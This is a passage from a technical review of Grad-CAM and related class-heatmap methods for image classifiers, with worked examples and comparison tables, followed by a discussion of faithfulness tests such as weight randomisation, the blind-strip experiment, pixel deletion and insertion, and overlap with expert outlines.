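4   0       2   0
0  -4       0   1
```

The score is 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4. The slopes average zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank, although the whole score comes from this channel.

A second problem arises when the head is not linear. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a), where a is the average of a channel. The score rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If a is 2, the slope is zero, so the Grad-CAM weight is also zero, even though removing the channel would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) argues that, because of such effects, gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features. Its method averages the gradient terms along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If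 a rises from 0 to 2, the average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 recovers the full score of 1. The method needs several backward passes, and its result depends on the path and the baseline.

### The original results

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet with an unmodified VGG-16 and drew boxes around the region above 15% of the heatmap's maximum.

| Method | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
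|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (Simonyan and colleagues) | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| CAM, rebuilt network | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |

Grad-CAM was slightly better than CAM on the top-1 measure and slightly worse on top-5. A localisation counts as correct only if the class is also correct, so part of Grad-CAM's top-1 result comes from its more accurate classifier. When the top guess was right, the box was also right in 62% of cases for Grad-CAM (43.49/69.62) and 64% for CAM (42.80/66.60). Grad-CAM's main advantage was therefore that it produced comparable boxes without rebuilding the network.

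The final version of *Grad-CAM* adds a test that uses heatmaps as rough outlines for training a segmentation network. Replacing CAM's heatmaps with Grad-CAM's raised the IoU from 44.6 to 49.6 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects.

The human studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a fine-grained picture of pixel gradients called guided backpropagation. In the first study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each visualisation represented. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The heatmap clearly helped, but 61% is a modest result because random guessing would be right half the time.

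In the second study, 54 workers compared visualisations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. On average, the workers favoured the better network with both methods, and did so more strongly when the heatmap was added.

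Selvaraju and colleagues also used the heatmaps to find a fault in a network. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Accuracy on a gender-balanced test set was 82%, and the heatmaps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the classes the same size, accuracy rose to 90%. This improvement was much stronger evidence that the imbalance was the cause than the heatmaps, which had only suggested it.

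### Changing how gradients become weights

Later methods mostly keep the weighted sum. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 methods published since 2016 and finds that most differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they use and how their inventors evaluate them.

Grad-CAM++ was designed for photographs with several objects of one class, which may activate different channels over areas of different sizes. It keeps only positive slopes and gives each position its own factor:

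αₖ = Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j) · ReLU(gₖ(i, j))

fₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i, j) · Σₐᵦ Aₖ(a, b))

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the second formula usually gives different positions nearly the same factor. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the product in the denominator was usually small compared with 2, so the factors stayed close to ½. For one sample photograph, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. A constant factor has no effect after scaling, so the formula in effect reduces to Grad-CAM with negative slopes set to zero. Across 10,000 photographs the factors again clustered around ½, but a few reached values such as −1,398,101 because the denominator came close to zero. Lerma and Lucas see no theoretical reason to give any position such a weight.

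They also dispute the derivation, which treats the factors as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. The same mistake applied to αx = x² would give α = 2x instead of α = x.

They found that Grad-CAM++ was in most cases no better than Grad-CAM with negative slopes discarded, and they attribute its better results in earlier comparisons to discarding those slopes. With this change, a channel whose slopes are all negative gets a weight of zero and can no longer darken places where it overlaps with supporting channels. This would make the heatmap cover more of the object, but it also removes evidence against the class. Some software already makes this change under the name "Grad-CAM", and some uses the probability instead of the class score, so two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may come from different formulas.

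XGrad-CAM starts from requirements that the weights should meet. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) proposes two of them:

- **Conservation:** the entries of the heatmap, before any ReLU, should add up to the class score.
- **Sensitivity:** removing a channel should change the score by the amount which that channel contributes to the heatmap.

Its weights average the slopes in proportion to the activations:

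αₖ = Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) / Σₐᵦ Aₖ(a, b)

In the one-channel example, the weight is 4 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. The heatmap has 8/3 in the top left corner and 4/3 in the bottom right, which add up to the score of 4. Removing the channel would also lower the score by 4, so the weight meets both requirements. But the bottom right position appears to support the class, even though its slope is −4. The requirements constrain each channel's total but not how it is divided among positions.

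### Measuring a channel's effect with forward passes

Ablation-CAM avoids gradients by setting one channel at a time to zero and recomputing the score. If S_c⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score without channel k, the drop per unit of activation is

αₖ = (S_c − S_c⁽ᵏ⁾) / Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

This handles the score that stops rising at 1. Removing the channel lowers the score by 1, so the channel gets a positive weight even though its slope is zero. But when two channels carry the same information and either is enough, removing one of them doesn't change the score, so both get zero weight. When the head is linear, the weights equal those of XGrad-CAM. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* notes that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM are equivalent on the last convolutional layer if the network has CAM's head.

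Ablation-CAM needs one extra forward pass for each channel, usually hundreds in total. Each pass can start at the altered layer, since nothing before it has changed. A later version, Ablation-CAM++, saves time by removing channels in groups, but this can smooth out fine detail.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, took a different route and altered the photograph. Their method enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, scales it to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the places where the channel responds stay visible. The network's output for the class on this masked photograph becomes the weight:

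αₖ = f_c(x ∘ Hₖ)

Here x is the photograph, Hₖ is the enlarged map, ∘ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and f_c is the network's output for class c. Some versions first subtract the output for a blank image.

Score-CAM therefore measures how useful the region marked by a channel is for recognising the class. A channel might respond all over a dog even though the classifier head doesn't use it. Its gradient would be zero and removing it wouldn't change the class score, but Score-CAM would give it a high weight because the masked photograph shows a dog. The masks, like all the enlarged heatmaps, also rely on each map position corresponding to the pixels beneath it. In addition, the darkened photographs are unlike the training images.

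Score-CAM requires a full forward pass for every channel in the layer, which means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Processing many masks at once reduces the running time, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM about eight times slower than gradient-based methods on their equipment. ReciproCAM, a later method, masks positions in the feature maps instead of pixels in the image. Eshghi and colleagues cite a reported speed-up of 148 times over Score-CAM.

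### A separate weight for each position

Grad-CAM's heatmaps get worse in earlier layers. The final version of *Grad-CAM* reports that heatmaps from the last group of blocks in a 200-layer ResNet located a cat and a dog correctly, but heatmaps from earlier groups, which have finer grids, did not. An early channel may respond to edges all over the photograph, and its single weight brightens the edges of the dog and of the fence behind it equally.

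LayerCAM gives every position its own weight:

L_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j) )

If an edge on the dog raises the score and an edge on the fence does not, only the first stays bright, even though both belong to the same channel. In the one-channel example, the heatmap has 4 × 2 = 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It correctly marks the position that raises the score but omits the −4 in the bottom right. HiResCAM, a related method, also keeps the negative products.

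LayerCAM can combine the finer grids of earlier layers with the stronger class information of later ones. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the layers. However, Eshghi and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution map can also show the wrong evidence in greater detail, for instance when the score depends on the background.

The benefit of combining layers also depends on the size of the object. No heatmap can show detail finer than one cell of its grid, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that combining layers stops being worthwhile once an object covers more than about four cells. Their method replaces Grad-CAM's uniform pattern with the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients, then merges several layers. Merging layers increased how often the heatmap's brightest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.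 Computing the patterns added 3% to Grad-CAM's running time.

### Leaving out the class, or comparing two classes

Eigen-CAM uses no class score at all. Write the activations of a layer as a table A with one row for each position and one column for each channel. The method finds the mixture of channels v₁ that accounts for the largest share of the activations and displays it:

L = A v₁

Eigen-CAM requires one forward pass and a matrix calculation (a singular value decomposition). In the two-channel example, channel 1 has the larger values, so the result is a 4 in the top left corner for both "dog" and "cat", although the evidence for "cat" is in the bottom right. Eigen-CAM can help find a prominent object when the classifier gets its class wrong. It cannot explain why a network chose one class over another, because it doesn't use the weights of the head.

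Finer-CAM addresses this comparison directly. Similar classes share much of their evidence, so a heatmap for one species of bird may highlight wings and a beak that would support a dozen others equally well. Finer-CAM replaces the class score with the difference between two scores. Applied to Grad-CAM, its weights are

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂(S_c − S_d)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where d is a similar class chosen for comparison. If the network has CAM's head, the result is the difference between two class activation maps, so the shift that softmax leaves undetermined cancels out. For "dog" compared with "cat", the example gives 1.5 in the top left corner and −0.75 in the bottom right, which the ReLU then sets to zero. Ordinary Grad-CAM had marked the bottom right as weak support for "dog", but this position supports "cat" more strongly.

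Eshghi and colleagues report that the change improved localisation on the CUB bird photographs for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. It works best when the reference class looks very similar to the target class. Comparing a sparrow with a fire engine would highlight most of the bird again.

### Cost and purpose

The cost of a heatmap depends mainly on the number of passes through the network.

| Method | Passes for one heatmap | Question it answers |
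|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Which channels would raise the score if they responded slightly more? |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 forward, plus 1 through the later layers per channel | How much would the score fall without each channel? |
| Score-CAM | 1 forward, plus 1 per channel | How well does the network recognise the class from the region a channel marks? |
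| LayerCAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Where would a stronger response raise the score? |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 forward | Which pattern dominates the layer? |
| Finer-CAM with Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Which regions favour this class over a similar one? |

Eshghi and colleagues recommend methods like Grad-CAM as a first check because they are fast and easy to apply. They decline to rank all 57 methods because the published scores come from different datasets, layers and thresholds. Their selection covers only certain publishers and venues, and it omits XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM.

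### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. Its layers use attention, which lets every token take in information from every other. Many also add a class token, which collects the information for the final classification and doesn't correspond to any patch.

In a vision transformer, the patch tokens can be arranged in a grid like the patches they came from. The k-th numbers of all the tokens then form activation map k, and the Grad-CAM formula applies unchanged. However, if the head uses only the class token, the patch tokens leaving the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the gradients must be taken at an earlier point in the network. A position in the map is also harder to tie to one part of the image than in a convolutional network, because a token can contain information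 from anywhere in the image after a single attention layer.

Displaying the attention weights shows how tokens exchange information but not what the class score depends on, so a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the result. Eshghi and colleagues describe a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that starts from the class score and passes shares of it back through the layers, including the connections that bypass attention. The method requires detailed access to the network and separate rules for its components.

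Other methods change the transformer. MCTformer trains several class tokens so that each class has its own attention map, and Prompt-CAM adds learned tokens for each class to a pretrained network. Like CAM with its rebuilt AlexNet, these methods explain a modified network.

### Heatmaps that borrow from other models

Several recent methods use large models trained for other purposes. S2C trains a classifier with the help of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects. Another method spreads a heatmap over regions that the vision transformer DINO treats as similar. Both are meant to make the heatmap cover the whole object, often so that it can serve as training data for segmentation.

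Eshghi and colleagues argue that such maps partly reflect the borrowed model. If a classifier recognises a dog mainly by its head, a heatmap extended to SAM's outline may also cover the tail and paws. The heatmap would then follow the dog's shape more closely but show less accurately what the classifier used. When SAM takes part in training, the classifier itself may change too, and the heatmap alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

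The CLIP model scores how well a picture matches a text, so its heatmaps depend on the user's wording. The prompts "a dog" and "a terrier on grass" give different scores, each with its own heatmap. gScoreCAM, a method for CLIP, uses gradients to choose the most promising channels and calculates Score-CAM weights only for those, which cuts the running time to about an eighth.

Eshghi and colleagues want future papers to state the network and layer, the score being explained, the scaling and threshold, the number of passes, and any outside model or prompt.

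## Tests of class heatmaps, 2018 to 2026

The methods in the previous section can give quite different heatmaps for the same network, photograph and class. It is hard to tell which is right, because nobody has a record of the regions a trained classifier relied on. Checking that a heatmap covers the dog in a picture of a dog is not enough, because a person could draw the same heatmap without running the network. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network computed. Each test can catch a particular kind of failure, so a method may pass one and fail another.

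### Replacing learned weights with random ones

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps for this by giving random weights to one layer after another, from the output down towards the input, and comparing the new heatmap with the original at each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a copy of the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The copy could only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

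Some pixel-based explanation methods produce pictures very similar to those of an edge detector, which needs no training and has no access to the network. This similarity gave researchers reason to be suspicious of those methods.

For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized. Grad-CAM heatmaps also became more fragmented in the label test. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture however many layers were random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM in their human studies. Much of the fine detail their participants saw may therefore have come from the photographs rather than from what the network had learned.

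Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later papers suggest. One of the experiment's measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch. On this measure, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as the pictures from the two methods that failed. The heatmaps' low resolution may explain this, since two smooth, mostly dark pictures can have similar patches almost everywhere even if their bright spots differ.

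Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. For two patches A and B from the same place in two heatmaps, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, while C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. Two identical patches score 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that output random noise would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well in the test.

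Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its pattern after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever weights the upper layers have. They gave random weights to the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth and explained its scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back towards the pixels one layer at a time. The lake, skin and grass in their photographs had little relevance before or after randomisation, while a hat and the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In ResNets, shortcuts carry activations past a randomised layer. When the researchers randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar too.

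The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, as its pictures highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network. A photograph with a single prominent object is a weaker test, because most heatmaps will mark that object whatever the network has learned.

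Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test on a classifier for brain tumours in MRI slices. They gave random weights first to the head alone, then to the layers from the head down to a middle block, and finally down to a shallow one. The table gives the absolute rank correlation between the new and original heatmaps, averaged over five random draws. A value of 1 means all positions kept their order from darkest to brightest. SVD-Fusion CAM is their own method.

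| Method | Head only | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

The two most striking values, 1.000 and 0.920, come from randomising only the head and leaving every convolutional layer trained. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the head, so its correlation has to be exactly 1. Both correlations fall to between 0.39 and 0.58 when the convolutional layers are randomised as well, so the heatmaps do depend on learned features. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM mostly reflect the structure of the image and not what the model learned. However, the heatmaps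 depend very little on how the head uses those features to choose a class, which is a serious fault in a class heatmap.

LayerCAM's value is probably high because the method discards negative slopes. When a method sums hundreds of channels, random weights of both signs tend to cancel, but random positive weights add up to something like the layer's total activity, which stays the same. Grad-CAM++, which also discards negative slopes, has the third-highest value. However, the experiment applied LayerCAM only to the deepest layer, and its inventors designed it to work on shallower ones too.

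Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, but their own method doesn't come first, and they don't use the test to rank the methods that depend on the head. Below the head, the results varied more between random draws than between those methods.

### Positions with no effect on the score

Dependence on the weights is a low bar. A heatmap can change completely with the weights and still mark places that had no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced one cause to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the slopes of a channel. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own slope and then adds up the channels:

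L_c(i, j) = Σₖ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In this example, there is one channel, and the head has a separate weight for each position.

```
activations   head weights   Grad-CAM   HiResCAM
2  2          3 -1           1  1       6 -2
2  0          0  0           1  0       0  0
```

The score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. The weights average 0.5, so Grad-CAM halves every activation and shows three positions supporting the class equally. Only the top left position does support it. The top right lowers the score by 2, and the bottom left has no effect because its weight is zero. HiResCAM shows each position's contribution, and its entries add up to the score.

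The proof that this always works for such a head is short. With a single fully connected layer after the last convolution, the score is

S_c = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + b

The slope for each activation is its weight, so the entries of HiResCAM are the terms of this sum, grouped by position.

Draelos and Carin do not claim this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as AlexNet or VGG, where the slopes change with the input. They also do not claim it for heatmaps from earlier layers. The proof concerns positions in the last activation maps rather than pixels.

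The criticism of Grad-CAM doesn't apply to many networks in common use. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet have CAM's head, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap at the last layer. Draelos and Carin had to use variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling to make the methods differ. They then measured how far each heatmap was from the positions the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because the standard, taken from the proof, was the HiResCAM map itself.

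Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier for which part of the correct heatmap is known in advance. Their variant of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 maps in its last convolutional layer. They fixed the weights between the bottom nine rows and the head at zero, then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. Because the receptive fields of the top five rows extend further down the image, the network is completely cut off only from the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. It still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

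They tested it on two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. One set was made by joining pairs of photographs, and the other came from an image generator. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole image.

| Method | Share in the blind strip, joined photographs | Share in the blind strip, generated images |
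|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each share is the square root of the fraction of a heatmap's squared values that lies in the strip. A completely uniform heatmap would score √0.24, or 49%, and a heatmap with a share of 22.7% has only about 5% of its squared values there. Grad-CAM marks the strip much less than the rest of the image, while Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform heatmap. Every method that gives a channel one weight for the whole map marks the strip to some extent, because the lower animal activates many of the same channels as the upper one and the weight a channel gets from the upper part applies everywhere.

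HiResCAM avoids the strip because the slopes in the bottom nine rows of the maps are zero. For the same reason, its heatmaps are blank over the lower 61% of the image, although pixels in more than half of that area can affect the score. A method can therefore get a perfect result in this test even if its heatmaps leave out much of what the network can use.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and a linear head whose weights for the lower half of the maps are zero. All the other weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least

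(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²‖m‖/(hw)

Here V is the number of filters, h × w is the size of the map before pooling, and h′ × w′ is its size after pooling. The length ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever this patch isn't completely black, including in the half that the head ignores.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment because it applies only to untrained networks. With random head weights, the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average has to be positive. This proves that nothing in the Grad-CAM formula keeps an unused region blank. The trained VGG shows that the problem persists in a working classifier. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a sharp boundary, and a head that averages its maps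 can't use some positions of a channel without using the rest.

### Tampering with the heatmap

Someone with access to the weights can exploit the averaging of slopes deliberately. Suppose that the example network above gets a second channel.

```
activations   head weights   added to score   added to Grad-CAM
0  0          8  0           0  0             0   0
0  5          0  0           0  0             0  10
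```

The channel adds nothing to the score, because its activation and its weight are never both non-zero at the same position. But its weights average 2, so Grad-CAM adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the heatmap in the bottom right corner. That corner had been blank and is now ten times as bright as any other position, while the score is still 4. As long as the channel stays inactive in the top left corner, the network's outputs do not change for any image.

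According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned a network, instead of adding a channel by hand, with a loss function designed to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps unreliable. Other attacks leave the network unchanged and alter the image imperceptibly, so that the explanation changes but the predicted class does not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that these attacks were not aimed at CAM methods in particular.

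Tampering requires intent, so it gives little reason to doubt the heatmaps that researchers make of their own networks. It matters when a company shows heatmaps to an auditor or a customer as proof that its classifier uses acceptable evidence. The randomisation test would not reveal the deception, since new weights would change the manipulated heatmap as well. Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, so a heatmap that passes can still be wrong.

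### From map positions to pixels

An enlarged heatmap is accurate only if each map position represents the pixels beneath it. Draelos and Carin accept this assumption because convolutional networks generally preserve the layout of the image. The assumption failed in the blind-strip experiment, where HiResCAM left a large area blank even though information from that area reached the head through the rows above.

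Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, examined the assumption directly. They chose one position in the last activation maps and searched for changes to the photograph that would bring all the channels at that position to zero. Each step follows the gradient:

x ← x − η · ∇L / max|∇L|

L is the sum of the absolute activations at the chosen position, and η is 1/255, one brightness level. After 500 steps, they took the absolute difference between the altered and original photographs and blurred it. The result shows where the pixels had to change to suppress the activations there.

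In a photograph of a bear, some positions in the 7 × 7 grid of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. Face-recognition networks showed a clearer trend with depth. Positions in the top row responded to the upper part of the picture in a shallow network, as expected, but mostly to the middle of the face in two deeper ones. Zhang and Günther conclude that the assumption behind CAM fails in deep networks and that enlarged heatmaps are unreliable.

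The evidence consists of a few example images, and the method measures how sensitive an activation is to each input, which can differ from how much that input contributed. Suppose an activation is a = 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6 are measured from the average brightness. The whole value of 6 comes from x₂. But the gradient is (3, 1), so the search changes x₁ three times as fast as x₂ and reaches a = 0 at x₁ = −1.8 and x₂ = 5.4. The resulting picture therefore marks x₁ three times as strongly as x₂. Zhang and Günther adapted the search from a technique for adversarial attacks, which look for small changes with large effects, and they describe its results as "sensitivity patterns".

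CAM localised objects better than a fixed blob in the centre of the image, so positions in its maps must correspond at least roughly to positions in the image. But FAME's pictures give good reason not to treat the edge of a bright region as the edge of the evidence, especially in deep networks.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

The deletion and insertion tests alter pixels and need no assumptions about the inside of the network. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels one step at a time, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and records the probability of the class after each step. In the insertion test, it starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the pixels in the same order. Researchers plot the probabilities from each test as a curve and measure the area under it. A good heatmap should have a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

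For example, take an image of four equal patches with a class probability of 0.9. If removing the patches in the heatmap's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area under the probability curve is about 0.26. If a different order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, the area is about 0.51, because the most important patch was removed third instead of first.

These areas depend on the images and the network as well as the heatmap, so they need a baseline. Two applied papers from 2026 provide one by also removing and restoring pixels in random order. Both test 200 images against a blurred background, and they share two authors.

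*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tests Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a small network that recognises hand signs. Grad-CAM beat random order on both tests, with a deletion area of 0.081 compared with 0.211, and an insertion area of 0.888 compared with 0.605. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on both, with 0.110 and 0.774, but still clearly beat random order.

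*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reported a different result for plant diseases. It also tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, whose areas under the insertion curve were 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly better than the 0.902 of random order. On deletion, where lower is better, their areas were 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 of random order. The same Grad-CAM heatmaps had passed a randomisation test, becoming almost uniform when the head and the last stage of the network had random weights.

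Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise it after losing the heatmap's brightest region. They consider the insertion test more informative for such images. Their explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing that one test favoured the heatmaps and the other didn't. The pattern of the gaps may also matter. Random deletion leaves holes that damage the texture of the whole leaf, while heatmap-guided deletion first removes one connected region and leaves the rest intact.

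Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect the opposite effect in brain scans, that removing scattered pixels damages a scan less than removing one large blob. Their multi-layer heatmaps, which have finer structure, had a worse deletion area than their single-layer ones (0.510 against 0.453). In both cases the score depends on the shape of the gaps as well as the importance of the missing pixels, and removing single pixels in random order doesn't control for shape. Shifting or rotating the heatmap before the test would be a fairer control, because only the location would change. Qiu's control for chest X-rays did much the same with boxes.

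A more general objection is that the altered images look like nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because evidence was removed or simply because the image is unfamiliar. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares and noise create sharp edges, which may be features of some class. Blurring avoids these edges, but it may not remove the information, because modern networks can often recognise heavily blurred objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider the problem worse in MRI scans, where diagnosis depends partly on fine local texture, and they give the deletion test less weight for those images.

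In defence of pixel-deletion tests, every method in a comparison faces the same kind of distortion, and the alternatives have similar flaws. Binder and colleagues point out that deleting pixels gives a trained network implausible images, while randomising weights gives plausible images to an implausible network. The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation but clearly beat raw gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image with blurred patches.

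Methods also score better on tests that resemble them. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked photograph the highest class score, which is close to what the insertion test rewards. Yet in the blind-strip experiment it placed more of its heatmap in the unused area than any method except Eigen-CAM. FAME, which looks for the pixels that most easily change the output, does best when few pixels are missing. When the 10% of pixels each method ranked highest were removed from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27 on a deletion measure where higher is better. With half of the pixels removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 to 2.17.

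### Agreement with outlines and experts

Medical researchers often compare a heatmap with the area an expert would look at. This comparison is easy to understand and useful to a doctor, but it does not separate whether the network relied on the lesion from whether the heatmap correctly shows what the network relied on.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested a brain-tumour classifier that was right on 97.9% of the slices. For 859 slices with a tumour, they checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell inside the tumour's outline. The last three columns give the share of slices where it did.

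| Tumour | Share of the image | Cells of the 8 × 8 grid covered | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Pituitary tumour | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 12.3% |

A randomly placed point would hit a pituitary tumour about 1.4% of the time, so Grad-CAM does no better than chance on these tumours. We can infer little about the classifier from this, because the enlarged heatmap has its peaks at the centres of the grid cells. The average pituitary tumour is smaller than one cell and can easily lie between those peaks.

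Size doesn't explain the gap between gliomas and meningiomas, which cover similar numbers of cells. Meningiomas have sharp margins, so the evidence for them probably lies mostly within the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. If the classifier uses that swelling, a faithful heatmap will mark it and score lower because it lies outside the outline. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it, which they could have done by altering the swollen tissue and measuring the effect on the classifier's score.

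LayerCAM's heatmaps matched the outlines more often than those of Grad-CAM or HiResCAM for all three tumour types, but they also barely changed when the head had random weights. A heatmap can therefore highlight the tumour without reflecting why the network chose "glioma" over "meningioma". In a scan with one conspicuous abnormality, a map of general activity may be enough to locate it.

Draelos and Carin found a similar conflict in ordinary photographs, using networks for which HiResCAM's contributions are exact. With the best threshold for each method, class and network, Grad-CAM's heatmaps had an average IoU of 31.8% with the objects' outlines on their ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM's. Online workers compared the two methods' heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs and, for most classes, more often judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM did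 better in both comparisons, despite being less exact, because it spread its heatmap over more of the object than the network had used.

They conclude that overlap should never be used to measure faithfulness, since a classifier may recognise trains by the tracks. In their view, only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of network. Most of the field could not meet that standard, and even their own proof stops at the last activation maps. Experiments such as the blind strip can still expose errors in networks for which no proof exists.

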